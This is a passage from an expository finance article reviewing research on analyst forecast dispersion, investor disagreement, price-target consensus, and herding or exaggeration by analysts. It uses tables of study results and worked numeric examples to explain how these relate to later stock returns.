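Investors who already own such stocks can sell them without paying a borrowing fee, and avoiding disputed stocks brought most of the gain in the original study. Selling them is still profitable only if they are still overpriced, and returns since 2001 show little sign of that except among stocks that are expensive to borrow.

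### Other countries

In *The Dispersion Effect in International Stock Returns* (2014), Leippold and Lohre found that high-dispersion stocks also underperformed in several European countries. This makes it less likely that the US result was luck. But the evidence is not fully independent, because European and US share prices rose and fell together during the internet boom.

Smaller markets are harder to test because few analysts cover each company. If every company had the same true disagreement and analysts' forecasts followed a normal distribution, the measured standard deviation would still vary between companies by about 24% of its average with ten analysts per company, and by about 75% with two. Sorting on such a noisy measure puts many companies in the wrong group, which shrinks any real difference in returns. So a weak result in a small market may mean only that dispersion is a poor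 measure of disagreement there.

Different short-selling rules could also produce real variation between countries. Under Miller's argument, disagreement should matter more where regulators ban or restrict short selling, provided there are enough optimists to hold all the shares.

### Measuring disagreement without analysts

Researchers have also looked for disagreement among investors, whose trades set share prices. Chen, Hong and Stein (2002) counted the mutual funds that own each stock. Few mutual funds sell short, so a fund with a low opinion of a company usually doesn't own it. If 100 of 1,000 funds hold a stock in one quarter and 80 hold it in the next, the breadth of ownership has fallen from 10% to 8%. The price then leaves out the views of more pessimists, and Miller's argument implies lower returns.

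Options offer another measure, because pessimists who cannot borrow shares can buy put options, which gain value when the share price falls. Travis Johnson and Eric So (2012) compared the volume of options trading in each company with the volume of trading in its shares. Yan (2011) compared the prices of puts with those of calls, which gain value when the share price rises. Trading volume could also serve as a measure, because people trade more when they disagree, as in Scheinkman and Xiong's model. Short interest, the fraction of a company's shares that investors have sold short, could too.

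Chen and Zimmermann reproduced all of these results over the original papers' periods:

| Lower later returns go with | Period | Gap, percentage points a month | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High forecast dispersion | 1976–2000 | 0.65 | 3.05 |
| A fall in the number of funds owning the stock | 1979–1998 | 0.69 | 3.69 |
| High trading volume relative to shares outstanding | 1962–1991 | 0.91 | 3.87 |
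| High short interest | 1976–1993 | 0.83 | 5.30 |
| High options volume relative to share volume | 1996–2010 | 0.68 | 2.04 |
| Expensive puts relative to calls | 1996–2005 | 1.78 | 7.62 |

Every row has the sign Miller's argument predicts, and four of the five other measures have a clearer result than forecast dispersion. But several of these measures capture more than disagreement. Short interest and expensive puts show that pessimists are active, so they also reflect a view about the direction of the price. When shares are expensive to borrow, option prices tend to adjust for the fee, so part of the 1.78 points would probably go to the share lender. High trading volume makes a stock easy to sell, and investors may accept a lower return for that convenience.

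All of these periods end by 2010, but trading volume is one measure with newer data. In Chen and colleagues' 2001–2025 sample, the most heavily traded fifth of stocks earned about 5 percentage points a year less than the least traded fifth, or roughly 0.4 points a month.

Social media lets researchers observe opinions directly. If each bullish message about a stock counts as +1 and each bearish message as −1, the standard deviation of the messages is

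$$\text{disagreement} = \sqrt{1 - (\text{average message})^2}$$

Cookson and Niessner (2020), in *Why Don't We Agree?*, measured disagreement in messages on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Their measure is 1 when opinion divides evenly and 0.6 when nine messages in ten are bullish. They found that about half of the disagreement was between people who used the same approach, such as studying company accounts, and that this half was more closely related to trading volume. They treat disagreement within an approach as a difference in information and disagreement between approaches as a difference in interpretation, and conclude that information matters more for trading. The result doesn't show whether disagreement lowers later returns.

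### Disagreement about the whole market

If disagreement makes individual stocks overpriced, a general rise in disagreement should make the whole market overpriced. Yu (2010), in *Disagreement and Return Predictability of Stock Portfolios*, took the standard deviation of analysts' forecasts of each company's long-term earnings growth and averaged it across US companies, weighting by market value. Growth forecasts are already percentages, so the standard deviation doesn't need to be divided by the mean forecast, which might be close to zero. Between December 1981 and December 2005, the standard deviation averaged 3.23 percentage points and the growth forecast averaged 14.23% a year.

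Yu measured disagreement using earnings forecasts for individual companies because only about 20 analysts forecast earnings for the whole S&P 500, and investors can agree about the index while disagreeing about which companies will do well. The company-based measure predicted returns much better than the one based on index forecasts.

When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, the market's return over the next year was 6.6 percentage points lower, for example 2.4% above the Treasury bill rate instead of 9%. The t-statistic was 2.59. The timing also fits Miller's argument. Prices tended to rise as disagreement increased. About half of any rise in disagreement disappeared within a year and nearly all of it within three. The effect on two-year returns was roughly double the effect on one-year returns.

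Growth stocks, whose prices are high relative to book value, were more sensitive to disagreement than value stocks, whose prices are low relative to book value. A one-standard-deviation rise in disagreement preceded returns that were 8.17 points lower for growth stocks and 2.58 points lower for value stocks. Yu expected this, assuming that buyers of growth stocks are more optimistic to begin with. Hong and Sraer (2016) used a similar idea to explain why stocks that move a lot with the market don't earn as much extra return as standard theory implies. They argued that when investors disagree about the economy, they also disagree about those companies, so optimists bid up their prices most.

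However, 24 years contain only about 24 separate one-year returns, and one extraordinary bubble. *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability* (Iachan and Riva, 2024) extended the data to December 2022 and found that the relation often fails in the longer sample or when the regression includes other variables. The ratio of share prices to average past earnings predicted returns better than disagreement did. Both were high just before the internet bubble burst, so it's hard to tell which of them predicted the fall.

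Iachan and Riva also tested the relation out of sample, repeatedly re-estimating it from past data only to forecast returns from July 2007 to December 2022. Disagreement had no meaningful predictive power, alone or with other variables. They cite Huang and colleagues (2021), who found that individual disagreement measures all fail such tests but that an index extracted from several of them predicts returns.

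The averages in the two studies suggest one reason for the failure. Iachan and Riva's measure averages 3.61 points for 1981–2022. It may not be comparable with Yu's, because they require at least three analysts per company, but if it is, the average for 2006–2022 must have been about 4.15. Yu's regression would then have predicted that the market would earn about 7% a year less than Treasury bills in those years. In fact, the average twelve-month market return over the whole 1981–2022 period was 13%. Unusually high disagreement may still be a bad sign, but an investor in 2006 could not have known what level would be usual over the next 17 years.

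*Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (Babiak, Baruník and Kurka, 2026) compares 50 existing predictors of the US market with a new one, using data from December 2000 to December 2022. Only six of the 50 kept independent predictive power both in the original sample and out of sample, and analyst forecast dispersion was not one of them.

Babiak and colleagues' own predictor uses five-minute returns to measure whether each stock's biggest moves on a given day were up or down, then takes the spread of that figure across stocks. A wide spread preceded low market returns over the next one to twelve months, mostly around interest-rate announcements by the Federal Reserve. One version explained about 4% of the variation in the next month's return and 11% over six months. They interpret the spread as a sign that investors hold different beliefs, but they also found it unrelated to existing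 measures of disagreement, so either those measures are poor or the new one captures something else. Among the 50, total short selling in the market was the most closely related to it.

### Dispersion as a guide to where other signals work

Dispersion may be more useful combined with another signal than alone. Chen and colleagues turned each stock's last 20 trading days into a chart and used an image model trained on ordinary pictures to find the 1,000 most similar charts from the past. Their forecast was the average return in the five days after those charts. Within each dispersion group, they compared the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts to the fifth with the lowest.

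The gap was 8% a year in the low-dispersion group and 27% a year in the high-dispersion group, before costs. The three groups in between had gaps of 5%, 5% and 11%, so most of the increase comes in the high-dispersion group. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the model further on stock returns from 1993 to 1999. Its gaps were larger, at 21% among low-dispersion stocks and 76% among high-dispersion ones.

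They explain the pattern by the cost of trading against pricing errors. If disputed stocks are risky and expensive to trade, few investors will correct their prices, and more mispricing will remain for a signal to detect. But disputed stocks also have more volatile prices, which widens the gap in returns between any two groups of them. The t-statistics, which rise from 5.79 to 8.12, help to separate the two effects. The return in the high-dispersion group is more than three times as high, but the return per unit of risk is only about 1.4 times as high.

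Other markers of hard-to-trade stocks do at least as well. These are the gaps for the same image model before its extra training, in percent a year:

| Stocks sorted by | Gap where trading should be easiest | Gap where it should be hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | 5 | 42 |
| How far trades move the price | 4 | 46 |
| Fee for borrowing shares | 2 | 26 |
| Forecast dispersion | 8 | 27 |

Each row is a separate sort, so sorting by dispersion may only pick out small companies. To show that dispersion adds something beyond size, researchers would have to compare high- and low-dispersion stocks of similar size.

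Trading costs are a serious problem for this use of dispersion too. Across all stocks, the original image model earned 26% a year before costs and lost 6% after costs, assuming each trade costs 0.1% for the largest companies and 0.2% for the rest. Costs of that size would probably also wipe out the 27% gap among high-dispersion stocks. The model with extra training earned 85% a year before costs and 55% after, but these costs leave out borrowing fees.

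The same data show why dispersion is a poor signal by itself. Among the stocks that the original model ranked highest, those with high dispersion earned 12 points a year more than those with low dispersion. Among the stocks it ranked lowest, those with high dispersion earned 7 points less, although that difference could be due to chance. With the further-trained model, high-dispersion stocks earned 29 points more in the highest-ranked group and 25 points less in the lowest-ranked group, and both differences were statistically significant.

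## Price targets: when the consensus predicts returns and when it reverses

Dispersion may help investors judge how reliable the consensus is. Price targets are the simplest place to test this because each target implies a return. If a share costs $50 and the average target is $60, analysts expect a 20% rise over the next year. Palley, Steffen and Zhang (2025), in *The Effect of Dispersion on the Informativeness of Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, found that stocks with higher implied returns went on to earn higher returns when analysts' targets were close together, but lower returns when the targets were far apart. Among stocks with high implied returns, buying those with low dispersion and shorting those with high dispersion would have earned more than 11% a year before costs.

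### The consensus on its own

*Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, a 2019 draft by the same researchers, covers 465,797 monthly observations of US stocks from July 1999 to June 2018, or about 2,000 stocks a month. It includes only stocks with at least four targets and a price of at least $5. The average consensus target implied a return of 21.7%, but the stocks returned 9.3%. Australian analysts have also been too optimistic more recently. Of 217 stocks in Market Index's *Why your ASX stocks never hit analyst target prices* (2026), only 42 finished within 10% of their April 2025 consensus target, and almost twice as many fell short of their target as beat it.

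Analysts' optimism matters for choosing stocks because it varies from stock to stock. Palley and colleagues sorted stocks each month into ten groups by implied return. Over the next year, the eight groups with the lowest implied returns earned between 9.6% and 11.3%, in no useful order. The top group, with an average implied return of 82%, earned only 4.6%. A target far above the share price was therefore a warning of low returns. Such targets were most common among smaller companies.

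### Sorting by dispersion first

Palley and colleagues measure dispersion as the standard deviation of the price targets divided by the share price. In May 2019, the 25 analysts covering FedEx had an average target of $208.28, with a standard deviation of $40.99. The share price was $178.78, so the implied return was 16.5%. The dispersion was 23%, above the sample average of 18%. Investors could find the consensus free on sites such as Yahoo Finance, but had to pay a data provider for the dispersion.

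Palley and colleagues sorted stocks into ten groups by dispersion, then sorted each of those into ten by implied return. That makes 100 groups of about 20 stocks each. The table shows five of the ten dispersion groups, with average returns over the next year in percent:

| Dispersion of targets | Lowest implied return | Highest implied return | Difference | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 9.12 | 11.53 | +2.41 | 2.05 |
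| Second | 9.08 | 10.50 | +1.42 | 1.16 |
| Fifth | 9.43 | 6.96 | −2.47 | −1.75 |
| Eighth | 10.47 | 5.52 | −4.95 | −3.18 |
| Highest tenth | 9.36 | −0.15 | −9.51 | −4.86 |

The evidence that the consensus misleads at high dispersion is much stronger than the evidence that it helps at low dispersion. The difference was positive in only two of the ten groups, and significant in only one. Even there, the t-statistic of 2.05 is probably too high, because it doesn't seem to account for overlapping returns. Palley and colleagues measure a new twelve-month return every month, so consecutive returns share eleven months, and the whole sample contains only 19 separate years.

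The strategy does pass a stricter test that uses one month's return at a time. After allowing for the market, size, value and momentum, the long-short portfolio had an alpha of 2.13% a month (t-statistic 4.48). With profitability and investment factors in place of momentum, the alpha was 1.39% (t-statistic 2.89). Nearly all of that 1.39% came from the short side, since high-target stocks with high dispersion had an alpha of −1.25% a month, while those with low dispersion had an insignificant 0.14%. Dispersion therefore helped investors mainly by showing which high targets to ignore.

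The results also depend on how researchers measure dispersion. Feng and Yan (2016) found that stocks with more dispersed price targets earned higher returns, the opposite of what Palley and colleagues found. Feng and Yan's measures were almost unrelated to the dispersion of earnings forecasts, whereas in Palley and colleagues' data the correlation between the two kinds of dispersion was above 0.33.

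### Stale targets

Palley and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. One is that some analysts are slow to cut their targets after bad news. Suppose five analysts all have a target of $60 for a $50 share, and bad news then sends the price down to $35. Three cut their targets to $40 and the other two do nothing. The average target is now $48, so the implied return has risen from 20% to 37%, and dispersion from zero to 31%. The three who cut their targets expect a return of only 14%. The stock now ranks high on both measures because two analysts have not reacted.

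Analysts revise their price targets about 2.8 times a year on average, compared with 3.8 times for annual earnings forecasts. The reasons Scherbina described for withholding bad news about a company also apply to targets. Even a new target may lag behind events. Ben-David and Chinco found that the ratio of share price to earnings over the past twelve months accounts for 91% of the variation in price targets. An analyst who values a troubled company at last year's ratio will set the target too high.

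The other explanation is Miller's, that disputed stocks become overpriced when short selling is constrained. It can work together with stale targets, which explain why the consensus is too high. But the stock earns a low return only if its price is also too high. For that to happen, some investors have to believe the target, and something has to stop others from selling the stock down to the right price.

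In the quarter of stocks with the highest dispersion, those with the highest implied returns had done about 66 percentage points worse over the previous year than those with the lowest. In the quarter with the lowest dispersion, the gap was about 21 points. High targets on disputed stocks therefore tend to follow a sharp fall in the share price, which fits the stale-target explanation.

The direct evidence that analysts left those targets unchanged is weaker. Palley and colleagues found no significant relation between implied returns and recent target revisions among high-dispersion stocks, and took this as a sign that analysts update slowly. But that estimate is about 50 times less precise than the one for low-dispersion stocks, so a strong relation could still exist. Among the quarter of stocks with the highest dispersion, the targets that gave the highest implied returns were on average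 only about six days older than those that gave the lowest (roughly 109 days against 103). A few very old targets could still distort these averages.

In a better test, Palley and colleagues dropped the old targets. They recalculated the consensus and its dispersion using only targets issued in the same month, and then using targets from that month and the one before. Both times, the effect of dispersion on the consensus's predictive power was about a third smaller than in the same stocks with all targets included. Old targets therefore explain at most about a third of the effect. They may explain less, because dispersion is a noisier measure when it comes from fewer targets, which would also weaken the result.

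Palley and colleagues also replaced the dispersion of targets with the dispersion of earnings forecasts, which slow target updates do not affect. The effect was about 60% as strong. With both measures in the regression, the dispersion of targets kept about 80% of its original effect and the dispersion of earnings forecasts was only marginally significant. In 2019 they concluded that both mechanisms contribute. In the published version, they attribute the pattern to stale targets caused by analysts' incentives, a stronger conclusion than the 2019 tests support.

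Returns around earnings announcements suggest that mispricing is involved, whichever mechanism causes it. Among high-dispersion stocks, those with the highest implied returns did about 0.7 percentage points worse than those with the lowest in the three days around each announcement. Over four announcements a year, that would add up to almost 3 points of a yearly gap of about 9, in only 12 trading days. Compensation for risk would probably not be so concentrated on those days.

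### Which investors believe the target

To see whether short-sale constraints matter, Palley and colleagues split the sample in half by short interest, after allowing for company size and institutional ownership, and separately by institutional ownership, after allowing for size. Their regressions imply the following differences in the next year's return between the stocks with the highest and lowest implied returns, in percentage points:

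| Stocks | Lowest-dispersion quarter | Middle half | Highest-dispersion quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.2 | −4.5 | −9.0 |
| Low short interest | +1.2 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| High short interest | +0.4 | −2.8 | −7.6 |
| High institutional ownership | +0.2 | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Low institutional ownership | −1.3 | −5.7 | −12.7 |

(The −4.5 may reflect a misprint, since the 2019 draft gives the same coefficient and t-statistic for two different variables, but the other rows show a similar pattern.)

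High dispersion made the consensus much more misleading only among stocks with high short interest or low institutional ownership. In other stocks, high targets were still followed by returns 3 to 4 points lower, but high dispersion did not make this worse. Palley and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the negative relation exists only in the first group. The first column also shows that even when analysts agreed, the consensus had almost no power to rank stocks once the regression controlled for size, value and recent returns.

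Institutional ownership could matter for two reasons. When institutions own little of a company, its shares are harder to borrow. Individuals also own more of it, and they are more likely to rely on a free consensus target without knowing how much the targets differ. Splitting stocks by institutional ownership cannot distinguish between these reasons, because both predict the same result. Short interest is as ambiguous here as in the test by Doukas and colleagues, because short sellers may just have spotted the inflated targets.

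The reported returns leave out borrowing fees, which would probably have been high for these stocks.

### Ranking stocks within each analyst

Analysts differ in how optimistic they are, so a stock's consensus target depends partly on who covers it. One remedy is to compare each target only with the same analyst's other targets. According to LeCompte's *Use Analyst Target Price Forecasts to Rank Stocks?*, *Analysts Are Good at Ranking Stocks* (Farago, Hjalmarsson and Zeng, 2023) does this in two ways. The first subtracts each analyst's average implied return from that analyst's implied return for each stock, then averages the results across analysts. The second ranks each analyst's stocks and averages the ranks.

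Suppose an optimistic analyst covers stocks A, B and C, and a cautious one covers C, D and E:

| Stock | Optimist's implied return | Cautious analyst's implied return | Consensus | After subtracting each analyst's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | – | 30% | −10 |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | +2.5 |
| D | – | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| E | – | 15% | 15% | +5 |

The consensus ranks A second, although it is the optimist's least favorite stock. After the correction, A comes last, and E, the cautious analyst's favorite, comes first. The correction assumes that the two analysts' stocks are equally good on average, so if the optimist covers an industry that is about to do well, the method discards that information.

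Farago, Hjalmarsson and Zeng tested two methods on data from March 1999 to December 2021, buying the top fifth of stocks each month and shorting the bottom fifth. The first method earned 0.96% a month and the second 0.89%, or 0.57% and 0.47% with stocks weighted by market value. These returns are before costs. The highest, 0.96% a month, comes to about 11.5% a year, close to what Palley and colleagues earned from two groups that each held only a hundredth of the stocks.

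They used only analysts who issued targets for at least three stocks in a month, which probably also excludes old targets. But excluding old targets is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself, because the consensus still failed to rank stocks correctly when Palley and colleagues used only new ones.

Livnat, Segal and Tang (2025), in *Analyst Strong Views and Market Reactions*, rank stocks in a similar way. Whenever an analyst revises a target, they divide it by the share price, compare the result with the same ratio for the other companies the analyst covers, and label the top and bottom fifths as strong views. A portfolio based on these views earned around 17% a year between 2000 and 2023. Most of the abnormal return came from buying the favorites, which were mainly large companies, so this strategy depends much less on short selling.

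An older approach ranks stocks within industries. LeCompte's *Finding a Use for Analyst Price Targets?* reports that Da and Schaumburg did this for S&P 500 stocks from 1999 to 2004 and earned about 2% a month after adjusting for risk. Ranking within industries differs from ranking within analysts because 77% of the coverage lists that Livnat and colleagues examined spanned at least two industries. Fewer than half of the best and worst picks were the same under the two methods.

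### Counting optimists against pessimists

Another way to limit bias is to ignore how far each target is from the stock price. *Betting against analyst target price*, by Han, Kang and Kim, counts the targets issued for a stock during a month that are above the price at the end of the previous month, then subtracts the number below it. Three targets above and two below give a score of 1, whether the highest target is $55 or $500.

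They sorted US stocks into ten groups by this score from 1999 to 2020. Buying the stocks with the lowest scores and shorting those with the highest earned 0.75% in the next month (t-statistic 3.87) and 10.00% over the next year. Weighting stocks by market value changed the returns to 0.94% and 9.10%. The profit came mainly from the stocks they bought and was larger among big, heavily traded companies, the opposite of what short-sale constraints would produce.

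Timing explains at least part of this apparent conflict with the ranking studies. Share prices react to new targets, and in the month when analysts issued them, the highest-scoring stocks beat the lowest-scoring ones by 5.87 points. Suppose a share starts the month at $50, an analyst sets a target of $52, and the share ends the month at $53. The analyst counts as an optimist in the score, but an investor who buys at the end of the month pays more than the target.

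Han and colleagues consider two reasons for the reversal. Investors may take a low target as a sign of risk, so the price falls at once and later returns are higher. Or they may overreact to targets that contain little information and correct the price later. If risk were the only reason, the later gain should roughly cancel the initial loss. The gain over the next year is 10 points, well above the initial loss of 5.87, so they conclude that both reasons play a part.

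The score also depends heavily on how many analysts issue targets, because most targets are above the price. The top group averaged about 14 optimists and one pessimist per stock, and the bottom group about one optimist and five pessimists. Han and colleagues prefer the count to the fraction of optimists because investors should have more confidence in six optimists than in three. But nine optimists and six pessimists score 3, as do three optimists and no pessimists, so a divided group can get the same score as a small unanimous one.

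### Discounting the consensus without following the dissenter

Neither method is a rule for following an analyst who disagrees with the others. An analyst's favorite stock may also be the other analysts' favorite, and the low-scoring stocks that Han and colleagues bought were mostly ones whose analysts agreed that the price was too high.

The results of Palley and colleagues don't favor dissenters either. If only one of the five analysts covering the $35 share has cut the target to $40, the dissenter is up to date and the consensus of $56 is too high. A month later, four have cut their targets to $40 and one is still at $60. The consensus is now $44, still above what the up-to-date analysts expect, but this time the dissenter has the stale target. The dispersion is 26% both times, which is a good reason to distrust the consensus, but an investor would need the dates of the targets to know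 which analyst to believe.

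## Analysts who depart from the consensus: accuracy and returns

An analyst who disagrees with the others may know something they don't, may be exaggerating to get noticed, or may be working from old numbers. Studies of individual analysts have found signs of all three. Bold forecasts are more accurate on average than cautious ones, but analysts also tend to overstate their differences from the consensus, especially when they are more optimistic than their colleagues. Share prices react to a dissenting rating on the day it appears, so investors who act later have little left to gain.

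### Bold forecasts

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, call a revised forecast bold if it is above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. They class the rest, which move from the old forecast toward the consensus, as herding. Suppose an analyst's old forecast is $2.00 and the consensus is $2.10. A new forecast of $2.05 is herding, while $2.20 and $1.90 are both bold. A forecast of $2.11 is also bold, though it is only a cent above the consensus, because the size of the difference hardly matters.

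Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts, and that herding revisions were more closely related to the remaining forecast error. For example, an analyst forecasting earnings of $2.00 per share might privately expect $2.30 but publish $2.10 to stay close to the group. If earnings turn out to be $2.30, the 10-cent increase is followed by a 20-cent error in the same direction. An investor who recognizes a herding revision can therefore expect earnings to move beyond the new forecast in the same direction.

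Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for larger brokers and followed fewer industries. Bold forecasts may therefore be accurate partly because of who makes them, so an investor who already knows an analyst's record may learn less from a forecast's boldness.

### Testing for exaggeration

A bold forecast can be more accurate than a herding one and still be too far from the consensus. Early studies of herding looked at how closely forecasts cluster, but Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, point out that analysts also cluster when they have the same information or learn from one another's forecasts. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that the usual tests can falsely indicate herding in several settings where forecasters disagree for other reasons.

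Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, tested for herding by comparing each forecast with the earnings the company later reported. An analyst's honest best estimate should be too high about as often as too low, wherever the consensus is. If analysts herd, they set their forecasts too close to the consensus, so earnings usually exceed the forecasts that are above it. If they exaggerate their differences from the consensus, earnings usually fall short of those forecasts.

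The test averages the share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low. An average above 50% indicates that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus, which these papers call anti-herding, and an average below 50% indicates herding. Averaging the two shares cancels general optimism. If analysts were too optimistic and 60% of all forecasts proved too high, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the average would still be 50%. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the same test to forecasts of housing starts, the number of homes builders begin, and also found anti-herding.

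Chen and Jiang used two tests on 1.37 million quarterly forecasts by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001. One is a regression of the forecast's error on its gap from the consensus:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{earnings} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{forecast} - \text{consensus})$$

If analysts choose the right gap between their forecast and the consensus, the gap can't predict the forecast's error and β is zero. A positive β means the gap is too large. β equals 1 − h/k, where h is the best weight on private information and k is the weight the analyst actually uses, so an investor should keep a share of 1 − β of the gap. The other test counts how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and forecasts below it turn out too low.

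| Forecasts | β | Share of the gap to keep | Wrong on the same side as the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 81% | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | 25% | 67.4% |
| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 114% | 41.2% |

If a forecast is 10 cents above the consensus, an investor should expect earnings only 2.5 cents above it. If the forecast is 10 cents below, the best guess is 11.4 cents below. Both figures leave out the constant α, which captures any general bias. By Chen and Jiang's own formula, analysts with good news gave their private information four times the best weight, so the paper understates the problem when it describes the 0.75 as over-weighting by 75%.

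They call this pattern optimistic weighting and suggest it helps explain why high-dispersion stocks do badly. If analysts stray furthest from the consensus when they have good news to exaggerate, wide dispersion is a sign of inflated forecasts.

However, general optimism probably accounts for much of the difference between the rows. The last column implies that 67.4% of above-consensus forecasts were too high, as were about 58.8% of below-consensus ones, leaving about 41.2% that were too low. Averaging 67.4% and 41.2%, using the method of Bernhardt and colleagues, gives 54.3%, which is fairly mild exaggeration. The two values of β may have a similar explanation. Diether and colleagues found that the consensus is most inflated at companies where forecasts differ most, so a large gap in either direction would go with a forecast that is too high. Chen and Jiang argue that they can distinguish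 optimistic weighting from a plain upward bias, but a bias that grows with disagreement would be harder to separate. The two studies also differ on pessimists, as Jegadeesh and Kim report that, in the data of Bernhardt and colleagues, analysts below the consensus exaggerated too.

### Who exaggerates

Chen and Jiang tested whether analysts exaggerate on purpose. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecasts moved the consensus toward the earnings the company later reported. Exaggeration doesn't affect this measure, because a forecast on the correct side of the consensus counts the same at any distance. Among analysts with similar records, the less able ones exaggerated more. Overconfidence after a run of successes can't explain this on its own, because it would make exaggeration depend on analysts' records and not on their true ability. Chen and Jiang conclude that analysts know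 roughly how good they are and that the weaker ones take bigger gambles to stand out.

Incentives also seem to matter in other ways. Analysts exaggerated more when they covered heavily traded stocks, which bring their employers more commission. They leaned further toward good news when their employer later underwrote the company's securities. They exaggerated less early in their careers and close to the earnings announcement, when a mistake would probably harm their reputation more.

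Among equally able analysts, those with better records exaggerated more. For forecasts above the consensus, β was about 0.51 higher for an analyst at the 75th percentile of past performance than for one at the 25th. A lucky analyst may therefore start to exaggerate more just as investors begin paying attention.

Exaggeration may not be the norm. *Do financial analysts herd?* found strong support for an incentive to herd, using a natural experiment on the number of analysts. The test assumes that adding analysts brings forecasts closer together if analysts want to be close to one another, and spreads forecasts apart if they want to stand out. The evidence for exaggeration and the evidence for herding could both be right if analysts differ. Weibels, in *A Taxonomy of Analyst Forecasting Behavior*, compared price targets with machine-made forecasts of returns and found that some analysts herd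 while others deviate aggressively. Herding was associated with lower accuracy and was more common when returns were uncertain and careers were at risk.

### How a forecast can be accurate and exaggerated

A skilled analyst who exaggerates can still be more accurate than a weaker analyst who doesn't. Suppose the consensus has an error variance of 1. The skilled analyst should give private information a weight of 0.5 but gives it 0.7, while the weaker analyst correctly gives it 0.2.

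| | Skilled, exaggerating | Weaker, honest |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance from the consensus | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Error variance of the published forecast | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Error variance after the best correction | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A study of these two analysts would find that the bolder one is more accurate, as Clement and Tse did, and that the bolder one's forecasts overshoot, as Bernhardt and colleagues did. The best correction keeps 71% of the gap between the skilled analyst's forecast and the consensus. Chen and Jiang's data weakly support the first half of this account, with a correlation of 0.18 between an analyst's ability and typical distance from the consensus.

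The same regression implies that dissenters should get extra weight even though they exaggerate. By its estimates, the best prediction puts 81% of the weight on the newest forecast and 19% on the consensus that preceded it, whereas a simple mean of ten analysts puts 10% on the newest forecast. Even for forecasts above the consensus, where exaggeration is worst, the best weight is 25%, which is more than an equal share at any company with more than four analysts.

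The weight is so high because the analyst with the newest forecast has seen the earlier ones and can take account of them, whereas the earlier analysts couldn't have known what that analyst has since learned. Some of the 81% is therefore due to the forecast being the latest. Once nine colleagues have responded to the same news, the tenth analyst's forecast deserves far less weight.

Differences among analysts can also make the average forecast more accurate without any reweighting. Drake and colleagues found that a wider mix of forecast types was associated with both higher dispersion and greater accuracy.

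### Ratings far from the consensus

Jegadeesh and Kim looked for herding in buy and sell ratings by measuring how share prices reacted to them, because a rating can't be checked against a reported result as an earnings forecast can. If analysts prefer to stay near the consensus, one who moves away from it probably has strong evidence, and investors who understand this should react more. Investors should react less if analysts like to stand out, because an analyst may then depart from the consensus without strong evidence.

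They studied 49,255 upgrades and downgrades of one step on the five-point scale, from November 1993 to December 2005. The figures below are returns relative to the whole market, in percentage points:

| | Day of the change | Six months later, including that day |
|---|---|---|
| All upgrades | +2.03 | +4.85 |
| All downgrades | −3.14 | −3.45 |
| Extra move for each point further from the consensus | 0.75 | 0.88 |

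Suppose an analyst raises a stock from hold to buy, or from 3 to 4 on a scale where 5 is best. If the other analysts average 3.3, the new rating is 0.7 above them, and the stock's estimated gain that day is about 2.6%. If they average 4.3, the new rating is 0.3 below them, and the estimated gain is about 1.8%. Jegadeesh and Kim interpret the stronger reaction to ratings that move away from the consensus as evidence that analysts herd and that investors know it.

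An investor who bought at the end of the day of an upgrade could still have beaten the market by about 2.8 percentage points over the next six months, before costs. But that drift followed upgrades in general. The extra return for distance from the consensus was 0.75 on the first day, 0.70 after two months and 0.88 after six, and the differences between these figures are not statistically significant. Investors seem to have priced in the dissent on the first day. There was almost no drift after downgrades. Jegadeesh and Kim subtract only the market's return, so some of the drift after upgrades may reflect company size or momentum.

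Part of the first-day move may also be a response to company news, because analysts often change their views just after a company announces news and a daily return includes the reaction to both. Freeman Magazine, published by Tulane University's business school, reports research in which share prices moved only about 0.04% in the 40 minutes around daytime revisions to earnings forecasts. That finding doesn't invalidate the results on ratings, which express more of an opinion than forecast revisions do. Jegadeesh and Kim got similar estimates when they left out rating changes within three days of an earnings announcement, about a quarter of the sample, and when they counted only changes at least five days after another analyst's.

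The effect of distance from the consensus was stronger for downgrades, by 0.90 points for each point on the scale. Jegadeesh and Kim conclude that analysts are especially reluctant to depart from the consensus when they have bad news. Analysts at large brokers also seemed to herd more, as did those whose colleagues' ratings were close together. The published version, *Do Analysts Herd?* (2010), adds that analysts who rarely change their ratings herd more.

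Although analysts herd in their ratings and exaggerate in their earnings forecasts, the evidence on bad news is similar in both. Chen and Jiang found that analysts below the consensus understated their private information, and Jegadeesh and Kim found the strongest herding in downgrades. Scherbina also found evidence that pessimistic analysts keep quiet. A lone pessimist is therefore probably more informative than a lone optimist the same distance from the consensus. The share price usually reflects the pessimist's information within a day.

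Analysts' written reports may contain further information that investors are slow to use. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, used language models to turn the text of 1.2 million reports from 2000 to 2023 into forecasts of returns over the next twelve months. Portfolios based on those forecasts earned significant returns beyond what the analysts' own numbers predicted. The effect was strongest when there was bad news at the time, and it was also stronger for reports by skilled and experienced analysts. Prices may take longer to reflect the text because an argument takes longer to read than a rating.

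### Weighting analysts by past accuracy

In *Lured by the Consensus*, Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017) tested whether an analyst's track record is a good reason to trust them over others, using annual earnings forecasts from 1992 to 2015. For each company and year, they ranked analysts by the error of their last forecast before the announcement. They labeled the more accurate half high-quality and followed them into the next year.

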